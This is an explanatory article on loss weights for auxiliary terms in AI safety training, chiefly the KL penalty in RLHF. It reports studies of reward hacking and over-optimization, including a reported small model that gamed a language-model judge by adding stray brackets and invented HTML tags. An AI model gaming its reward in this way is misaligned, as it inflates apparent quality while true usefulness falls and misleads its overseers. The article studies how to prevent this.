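# Auxiliary Loss Terms in AI Safety Training and the Difficulty of Balancing Them

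## What are auxiliary loss terms, and what does a loss weight control?

An auxiliary loss term is a quantity that developers add to a machine learning model's main training objective to restrain or shape what the model learns. For example, when a company trains a chatbot to give answers that people like, it usually adds a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers drift from those of an earlier version. Many AI safety methods have this form. Each auxiliary term has a loss weight, a number that multiplies the term and so sets how much it counts relative to the main objective. Researchers also call this number a coefficient, or write it as beta, lambda or alpha. They can rarely derive its value from theory, so they usually try several values and keep one that works.

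### Losses, gradients and representations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a single number that measures how poorly the model performs on the training data. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. An algorithm called an optimizer moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient, computes a new gradient on a new batch of examples, and repeats. Because these updates depend on the loss only through its gradient, a term in the loss can affect the model only through that term's gradient.

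Most of the methods discussed here act during fine-tuning, which continues training an already capable model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the need to limit how much training changes the model to this starting point. Older reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards for its own actions, began from random parameters, so there were no existing abilities to lose. A pretrained language model begins with many abilities, and optimizing it for a reward can cause it to lose them. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and compare the model in training with it. According to Lambert, this copy is most often the instruction-tuned model (the version that has learned to answer questions), and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier in the reinforcement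 learning.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to properties of the text, such as its language or whether a request is harmful, so a loss can usefully act on representations as well as outputs.

### The weighted sum

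The general form of a loss with auxiliary terms is

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \sum_i w_i R_i$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the main objective, each $R_i$ is an auxiliary term and each $w_i$ is its loss weight. Four families of term recur in safety work.

A KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. It limits how much the model can exploit flaws in the reward, and it helps preserve the reference model's abilities and safe behavior.

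A sparsity penalty pushes most entries of a vector toward zero. Interpretability researchers use it to break a dense representation into a few active features that a person can inspect.

An orthogonality penalty measures the overlap between two sets of directions and is zero when they are at right angles. A developer can use one during fine-tuning to keep changes to the model away from directions that its refusals depend on.

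A representation-steering loss moves a model's internal representations toward or away from a chosen direction. Its safety uses include disrupting how the model processes a hazardous subject and suppressing an unwanted trait during fine-tuning.

Auxiliary loss terms have different units, so a weight of 0.1 on one is not comparable to a weight of 0.1 on another. A KL penalty is a difference of log-probabilities, a sparsity penalty is typically a sum of activation sizes, and an orthogonality penalty may be built from cosines, which have no unit.

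### A weight sets an exchange rate

At a minimum of the total loss the gradient is zero. With a single auxiliary term this means

$$\nabla L_{\text{main}} = -\,w\,\nabla R$$

The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the main gradient is $w$ times as long as the auxiliary one. A small move that lowers the auxiliary term would therefore raise the main loss by $w$ times as much, so the weight sets how much main loss is traded for a given reduction in the auxiliary term. With several auxiliary terms, the main gradient cancels the weighted sum of the auxiliary gradients.

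A one-parameter example makes this concrete. Let the main objective be $(x-1)^2$, which is smallest at $x=1$, and let the penalty be $x^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$. The total loss is $(x-1)^2 + w x^2$. Its derivative, $2(x-1) + 2wx$, is zero at

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

| Weight $w$ | Resulting $x$ | Main loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
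| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

The weight does not fix the level of either quantity. Suppose a new dataset moves the target of the main objective from 1 to 3, so that the loss becomes $(x-3)^2 + wx^2$. With $w=1$, the minimum is now at $x=1.5$ and the penalty is 2.25, nine times the earlier 0.25. A developer who needed the penalty to stay below 0.5 would now miss that limit, even though the weight and the exchange rate it sets are unchanged. One proposed remedy is to state the limit directly and let an algorithm adjust the weight (then called a Lagrange multiplier) until training meets it.

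As the weight varies, the minima trace out a trade-off curve of the best combinations of the two aims that the method can reach. Points on the curve are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither aim can improve unless the other gets worse. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Jin, Bu and colleagues, 2025) applies this picture to unlearning, the removal of targeted knowledge from a trained model. Its combined loss is $c \cdot L_R - (1-c) \cdot L_F$, where $L_R$ is the model's loss on text it should retain and $L_F$ is its loss on text it should forget. Dividing by $1-c$ gives the standard form, with forgetting as the main objective and a weight of $c/(1-c)$ on the retain loss. The paper compares $c$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which correspond to weights of about 0.11, 1 and 9.

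For any $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, the global minimum of this loss is Pareto optimal, so in principle a sweep over $c$ traces the whole curve. Jin and colleagues caution that this result covers only the global minimum, which training may never reach. They also note that a Pareto-optimal model can be useless, such as one that retains everything, including the text it was supposed to forget.

Evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced points on the trade-off curve, as de Weck and Willcox point out in an MIT lecture on multi-objective optimization. In the quadratic example, raising $w$ from 0 to 1 moves $x$ from 1 to 0.5, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 moves $x$ only from 0.100 to 0.091. This is a good reason to space the weights in a sweep by factors instead of equal steps. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that a fixed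 set of positive weights generically selects a single trade-off, though without convexity some points on the curve may not correspond to any weights.

Each point also requires a training run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two reinforcement learning algorithms by varying the weight on the KL penalty and plotting reward against KL divergence. This is fairer than comparing one run of each, because it shows whether one algorithm has a better curve or the two are at different points on the same curve. Its models have about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but a default run still took around five hours on four A100 processors.

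Real training can respond to a weight much less smoothly than the quadratic does. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two rewards, one for correct answers and one for staying under a length limit. The weights here apply to rewards rather than loss terms, but the question is the same. They held the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of over-long answers moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under the standard algorithm, GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under their own algorithm, GDPO. Over-long answers became clearly more common only when the length weight was lowered to 0.25.

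Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. The length limit is much easier to satisfy than the mathematics, so the model satisfies it almost regardless of the weight. GRPO's normalization can also cancel the weight. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, adds up the weighted rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, only the length reward varies, and its weight divides out, so weights of 0.25 and 1.0 produce the same training signal for that question. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying the weights after normalizing each reward separately, but it responded almost as weakly to changes in the weight, so the difference in difficulty probably explains much of the effect. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight from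 1.0 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-long answers, so the effect of a weight depends on the form of the term it multiplies.

### Why the same number can mean different things

Suppose that the penalty in the quadratic example is a quantity computed at every token of a 100-token answer, with the value $x^2$ at each. Averaged over the tokens, the penalty is $x^2$, and a weight of 0.1 gives $x = 0.91$ as before. Summed, it is $100x^2$, and the same weight gives

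$$x = \frac{1}{1 + 0.1 \times 100} \approx 0.09$$

Changing one line of code has turned a weak penalty into one that overwhelms the main objective. The developer would have to set the weight to 0.001 to restore the original behavior. If a paper reports "weight 0.1" without saying whether its code sums or averages, readers can't tell how strong the penalty was. With a sum, the penalty also gets stronger during training if the model's answers get longer.

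This matters particularly for the KL penalty, which accumulates token by token, while a reward model, the network that scores answers in this kind of training, usually gives one score to a whole answer. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* and similar work must therefore set a weight between quantities that scale differently with length. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) works out one consequence for models that reason at length, splitting their behavior into writing out an attempt, which takes hundreds of tokens, and making a single decision about it. A summed penalty on changes to the writing grows with the number of tokens, while the penalty on changes to the decision remains a single term, so the same weight restrains the writing hundreds of times more strongly than the decision.

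The way text is split into tokens also affects the KL penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "2024", which may take one to four tokens. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, so they get a larger total penalty for the same content. Some systems correct for this by dividing the penalty by sequence length.

The way a loss is averaged over tokens also affects how much each answer counts. Lambert computes the gradients for a batch with one answer of four tokens and one of seven. If the code averages within each answer first, each token in the short answer gets a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one gets 0.14. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch, or by a fixed maximum length, makes the gradients equal. The balance between short and long answers can flip when developers accumulate gradients over several small batches before each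 update. In the usual form of GRPO, the KL penalty is part of the per-token loss, so it is averaged in the same way as the main term. The averaging preserves the ratio between the two terms at any one token, but it changes how strongly the penalty acts on long answers compared with short ones.

Batch size changes the effect of a loss weight when one term scales with the batch and another does not. Suppose the code sums the main loss over $B$ examples but computes an orthogonality penalty on the parameters once per update. In the quadratic example, the total becomes $B(x-1)^2 + wx^2$, which has its minimum at $x = B/(B+w)$. A weight of 10 then gives $x = 0.50$ with a batch of 10 and $x = 0.91$ with a batch of 100. If the code averages the main loss over the batch instead, the minimum no longer depends on batch size, which then affects only the noise in each gradient.

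The width of a layer, meaning the number of entries in its representation, matters in a similar way. The standard example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's representations from a few active features. Its loss is a squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty proportional to the size of the feature activations. Doubling the magnitude of the representations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, which in effect halves the sparsity weight. To correct for this, Anthropic researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread multiply the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of a representation equals $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width. A typical entry then has a magnitude of about 1 in any model. Their stated aim is for a given weight to mean the same thing across models of different sizes.

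Differences can also appear within a single model. The forum post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports vastly different levels of sparsity in two layers from the same training run. The coefficient was meant to control the balance between sparsity and reconstruction, but it did not do so consistently.

The effect of a loss weight also depends on the scale of the main objective. If a new reward model gives scores ten times as large, keeping the old KL weight is equivalent to cutting it to a tenth. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) states the general rule that the terms with the largest weighted gradients dominate the total gradient. Equal weights work when the terms are on comparable scales, but otherwise the smaller terms have almost no effect. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that equal weighting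 can leave some tasks performing poorly. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step automatically, do not solve the problem because they act on the combined gradient of all the terms.

### Choosing several weights at once

When a loss has two auxiliary terms, the right weight for one depends on the other. If the quadratic example has a second penalty of the same shape, the loss is $(x-1)^2 + w_1x^2 + w_2x^2$ and its minimum is at $x = 1/(1+w_1+w_2)$. A developer who tunes $w_1$ alone to get $x = 0.5$ will choose $w_1 = 1$. Adding the second term with $w_2 = 1$ then lowers $x$ to 0.33, so $w_1 = 1$ no longer gives the intended result. A similar interaction can occur when a KL penalty and a representation-steering loss both hold a model near its starting point.

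The compute needed to tune loss weights jointly grows quickly with the number of weights. Trying three weights at five values each means testing 125 combinations. At the compute per run in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, that takes about 2,500 processor-hours for a one-billion-parameter model, not counting repeat runs. Other settings need tuning too. Jin and colleagues found that the same unlearning algorithm gave substantially different results at different learning rates (the size of the optimizer's steps).

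Some settings need more attention than others, however. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an algorithm's effective hyperparameter dimensionality as the smallest number of settings that someone must tune for each environment to get most of the performance that tuning them all would give. The paper sets the threshold at 95 percent of the fully tuned score, and for some variants performance levels off after tuning only three settings. In a safety method with five weights, only one or two might matter, but its developers would have to measure this.

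### Three measures of reliability

How much trouble a loss weight causes in practice comes down to three things that researchers can measure.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against each value of a setting. A curve that stays nearly flat over a wide range indicates that the method is easy to set up, while a narrow peak indicates that it will be hard to tune in a new environment. For the weight on an auxiliary term, the plot needs one curve for the main objective and another for whatever the term protects. The usable weights are those where both results are acceptable.

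The width of that range depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. In the quadratic example, if both losses must stay below 0.5, weights from 0.41 to 2.4 pass, a nearly sixfold range. Lowering the limit to 0.3 narrows the range to between 0.83 and 1.21. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the curve can therefore make almost any method look robust.

A sweep can also be too narrow to contain the best value. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* by checking whether the top tenth of their runs fell near the edge of the search range more often than runs overall. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, so the range probably did not exclude better settings.

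**Transfer to another model or dataset.** A narrow usable range for a weight is tolerable if the range stays the same across models and datasets. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the step size of DQN, an algorithm that learns to play games and control simple machines. Tuning for each environment separately picked widely different step sizes, and some that did well in one environment did poorly in another. Omi and colleagues, with 162,864 training runs across 114 datasets, likewise found that the importance of the learning rate varied substantially between datasets, but they still derived default settings that carried over well. Both works concern control tasks and games, and neither tests loss weights in safety training. The scale effects described above are a reason to expect transfer to be harder there, since changing the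 model alters layer widths, answer lengths and reward scales together.

A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the training data. Changing only the seed shows how much results vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied the seed while keeping the data, recipe and number of steps constant, and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the error usually quoted, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

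Safety scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same model after four passes through the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, because the widest spreads appeared when the models sampled their words instead of always picking the most likely one. The gap is still larger than many of the improvements a researcher might hope to detect after changing a loss weight.

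Lambert describes how teams that want the strongest possible model train the best few settings with several seeds and benefit when one run turns out unusually well. This is sensible for building a product, but it makes single published numbers even harder to interpret. Comparing the best of five seeds at one loss weight with a single run at another cannot show which weight is better.

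## What does the KL penalty do when a model is trained against a learned reward?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, it scores some unfamiliar ones inaccurately. Training raises the probability of any answer that it scores too highly. The KL penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far from the reference model, whose answers resemble those the reward model learned from.

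The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model's probabilities $\pi$ from the reference model's probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the two models matters. The version above averages over the trained model's own answers, and researchers call it the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the models and averages over the reference model's answers. The usual training objective is to maximize

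$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the loss weight.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

This objective has an exact solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

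Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is found by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalizing. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, and an answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, proves the same formula for a finite set of sampled answers and trains a model directly toward it.

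Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one normal and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reference model gives the second answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the normal one.

| Weight $\beta$ | Probability of the exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

A developer who tested weights of 1 and 0.5 would see little reason for concern, but at 0.1 the model almost always gives the exploit. The reference model's odds on the exploit are 1 to 99, and the reward multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the log-odds are $1/\beta - \ln 99$. The probability reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, at $\beta = 1/\ln 99 \approx 0.22$. Near that point the probability is most sensitive to the log-odds, and $1/\beta$ also changes faster as $\beta$ gets smaller. Halving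 the weight from 1 to 0.5 adds 1 to the log-odds, and halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 5. Going from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the probability of the exploit from 22% to 89%.

Making the exploit much rarer helps only modestly. If the reference model gave it once in a million answers, the crossover would come at $1/\ln 999{,}999 \approx 0.07$. The exploit would be 10,000 times rarer, but the weight at which it takes over would fall only by a factor of three.

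In real training, the model has far more than two possible answers, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The KL weight determines what that optimum is, while the learning rate and the number of steps determine how close training gets to it.

### Early ways of choosing the weight

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI avoided fixing $\beta$ in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust the weight during training:

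$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the measured divergence is twice the target, the error hits its cap of 0.2 and the weight rises by 2% at that update. If the divergence is below the target, the weight falls. In the two-answer example, a target of 0.5 nats holds the exploit at about 22%. That figure would not change if a new reward model doubled the reward gap, because the controller would double $\beta$. The developer still has to choose the target, and a limit on total divergence does not separate useful changes from harmful ones.

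Three years later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a stronger penalty could stop the model from getting worse at some standard language tasks during training. Raising $\beta$ cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on the reading-comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD, even at 100 times the default weight. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates reversed the declines on those tests with only a small drop in reward. Keeping a model close to the reference model's answers on chatbot prompts does not guarantee that it retains abilities used elsewhere, whereas training on pretraining text protects those abilities more directly.

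### Over-optimization and the size of the KL budget

Over-optimization means raising a proxy reward past the point where the true goal stops improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, which avoided the cost of collecting huge numbers of human judgments. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

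The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the reinforcement learning results fit

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so the decline set in later. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

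Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had diverged from its starting point. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

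If that result held everywhere, developers could drop the penalty, save copies of the model during one run, and pick the best copy. This would take much less compute than a sweep over $\beta$. They would still need a trustworthy way to compare the copies, because gold models exist only in synthetic experiments. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already discourages large steps away from a recent copy of the model, and they could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty.

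How much divergence is safe should depend on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for this. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

A KL budget well below $\ln M$ leaves information in the data unused, and one well above it risks over-optimization. More data helps only a little. In the rule's simplest form, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget from about 8 nats to 12.6 and the gain by about a quarter.

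Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm of $M$ explained 99.0%, but the predicted curve was significantly better for the two larger proxies. The researchers picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted the samples by the exponential formula above. Neither procedure trains the model, so it is still unknown whether the same budget suits a training run. The theory also assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare.

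### When the reward has a heavy tail

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

Their construction gives a small amount of extra probability to extremely high-scoring answers. Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% contributes at least 10 to the average reward and adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ also contributes at least 10, but adds only about 0.00015 nats. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the first change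 would add about 10 nats, because the reference model would almost never give such an answer.

The formula for the optimum breaks down in the same way. For an answer with reference probability $p$, the reward outweighs the penalty once $r/\beta$ exceeds $\ln(1/p)$, and in a heavy tail some answers exceed this threshold at every $\beta$. The normalizing sum $Z$ is then infinite, so the objective has no finite maximum however large the weight $\beta$ is.

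Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the utility has a light one, a model can get an enormous reward from error alone while being no more useful than the reference model. They extend the proof to language models by assuming that each new token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which are both reasonable descriptions of chatbot training.

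Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the utility and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the utility has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal model grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. However, they say that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that are related to the answers' content.

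Their measurements suggest that current reward models do not fall into the catastrophic case. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random token sequences and chatbot answers. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, and the one ambiguous case was consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one they found in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

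There are other reasons to doubt that training would end in catastrophe. A model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its reward can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though it can be over the range that matters. The harmful solutions are also one family among many that score highly, and training may not produce them. Developers can rule them out by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues think adaptive KL control would not be enough, because a model with a fixed divergence can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme while lowering quality elsewhere.

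### Moving the reference model and flattening the reward

If early stopping were all that the KL penalty provided, changing the reference model during training should make little difference at a given divergence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current model every so many steps. At the optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $i$ rounds the result is

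$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A single round with weight $\beta/i$ would give the same result. In the two-answer example, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ raise the probability of the exploit to 99.6%, so in theory resets gradually remove the protection.

On a Reddit summarization task judged by a gold reward model, resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the three other models also improved, and the third was essentially unchanged. Without resets, lowering $\beta$ did not match these gold scores at any weight tested. This result conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score depends only on the divergence, and it supports their warning about hyperparameters.

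Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the reward around the trained model. Exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model removes much of the reward. Long training between resets tends to settle on flatter regions, where the proxy is more accurate. They tried to get the same effect directly by penalizing the squared length of the reward's gradient, with no KL penalty. On a set of general instructions, this raised the win rate of a three-billion-parameter model to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither penalty. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which fits text poorly, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. Gradient regularization is also an auxiliary term with its own loss weight, and they chose the strength of each method by grid search.

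Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the reference model gradually. After every update, it becomes a weighted average of its old parameters, with share $\eta$, and the current model's. They show that, when gradients change slowly, training is stable if

$$\alpha \beta \lambda_{\max} < 1 + \eta$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the model's outputs respond to its most sensitive combination of parameters. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the largest stable KL weight, which is a reason to tune the two together.

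### Why the weight matters in some reasoning models and not others

Developers of reasoning models often replace the learned reward with a rule that checks the final answer. Such a rule is much harder to exploit, so the main reason for the penalty is weaker. Ackermann and colleagues showed this difference by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics against either a rule or a small language model acting as judge, and measuring its true accuracy.

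| Source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference when the model was trained with the rule, but training with the judge and no penalty destroyed the model's accuracy. Runs with a smaller model showed how such failures happen, as it learned to get high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. When this smaller model was trained with the rule, the penalty lowered its accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

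In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the KL weight hardly mattered when they trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward. Weights of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave average scores of 69.87%, 70.23%, 69.31% and 69.91%. The scores show no trend and span less than one point, so the differences may be chance. All of these weights are very small. With a reward gap of 1, a weight of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{100}$ at the optimum. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes the exact figure, but even the largest weight tested barely constrains the optimum. The sweep therefore shows that a weak penalty is unnecessary in this setting, but provides little evidence about the effect of a strong one.

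Kaddour reports the opposite result for a GRPO baseline. He trained small transformers to reverse sequences made up of two symbols, rewarding them only if the whole output was correct. Removing the KL penalty raised the error rate from 14.5% to 66.6% for sequences of length 7, and from 27.6% to 92.5% for length 8.

In Kaddour's runs, the KL penalty had a weight of 0.04 and measured divergence from a snapshot of the model taken when it produced the current batch of answers. The training made several updates from each batch, and a batch becomes a poorer guide as the model moves away from the snapshot. The penalty kept the model close to the snapshot during those updates, but did not limit total drift over training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead measured divergence from the fixed starting model, which could already solve many of the problems. Kaddour's models began from random parameters,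 so they had no earlier abilities to protect.

A further test supports this explanation. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the rewards contribute nothing to the GRPO update, and only the KL term changes the model. When Kaddour excluded such groups from training, the error rate rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Still, the two works differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes.

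The penalty can still matter when the reward is rule-based. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on mathematics, both without a penalty and with the usual penalty toward a fixed reference model. They counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. For the four-billion-parameter model, the penalty improved results on all six benchmarks and raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 29.4% to 46.5%. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it lowered results on all six, and for the smallest model the effect was mixed. The paper's error ranges come from resampling answers, so they do not include random variation between training runs.

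### How the estimator changes the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. Training code instead estimates it from the tokens that the model happened to produce. Let $w$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's. Two common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\ln w, \qquad K_3 = w - 1 - \ln w$$

Both estimators give the correct divergence on average when the tokens come from the current model. $K_3$ usually varies less and is never negative, so many developers prefer it. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the average value is correct.

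The clearest failure comes from adding $K_1$ to the loss. Its gradient is that of $\ln \pi$ for the sampled token, and the average over the model's own samples is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On average this penalty does nothing at any weight, and a larger weight only adds noise. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues confirmed the problem in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) by training two models at weights from 0.05 to 1. The seven-billion-parameter model became unstable at weights of 0.1 and 1, and the eight-billion-parameter model at every tested weight except 0.1. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward, where the code treats it as a plain number, gives the correct gradient, and the runs that did this were stable.

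Standard GRPO adds $K_3$ to the loss. As Zhang and Ba set out, this produces the gradient of the forward KL at each token, although the developer intended the reverse KL. If the answers in the earlier example are single tokens, the expected update vanishes where the exploit's probability $p$ satisfies

$$p^2 - (1-\beta)\,p - 0.01\,\beta = 0$$

| Weight $\beta$ | Exploit under reverse KL | Exploit under forward KL |
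|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

At a weight of 0.5, the intended penalty would hold the exploit at 7%, but the one actually applied allows 51%. The forward KL has no abrupt threshold and always leaves some probability on the normal answer, because it becomes infinite if the model stops giving a common reference answer any probability. A weight tuned with one estimator is therefore a poor guide for another. Zhang and Ba correct $K_3$ by multiplying it by a factor that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives another unbiased estimator of the divergence and its gradient, which uses the divergence at each position instead of only the sampled token's ratio.

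Where the code applies the penalty also matters. Yao and colleagues found that putting it in the reward made GRPO training collapse for all three model sizes, whereas Shah and colleagues found the same placement stable with $K_1$. The likely reason is GRPO's normalization, which Shah and colleagues' algorithm does not use. This normalization can inflate tiny differences in divergence and cancel $\beta$, just as it can cancel the weight on a length reward. Yao and colleagues avoid this by adding the penalty after the normalization.

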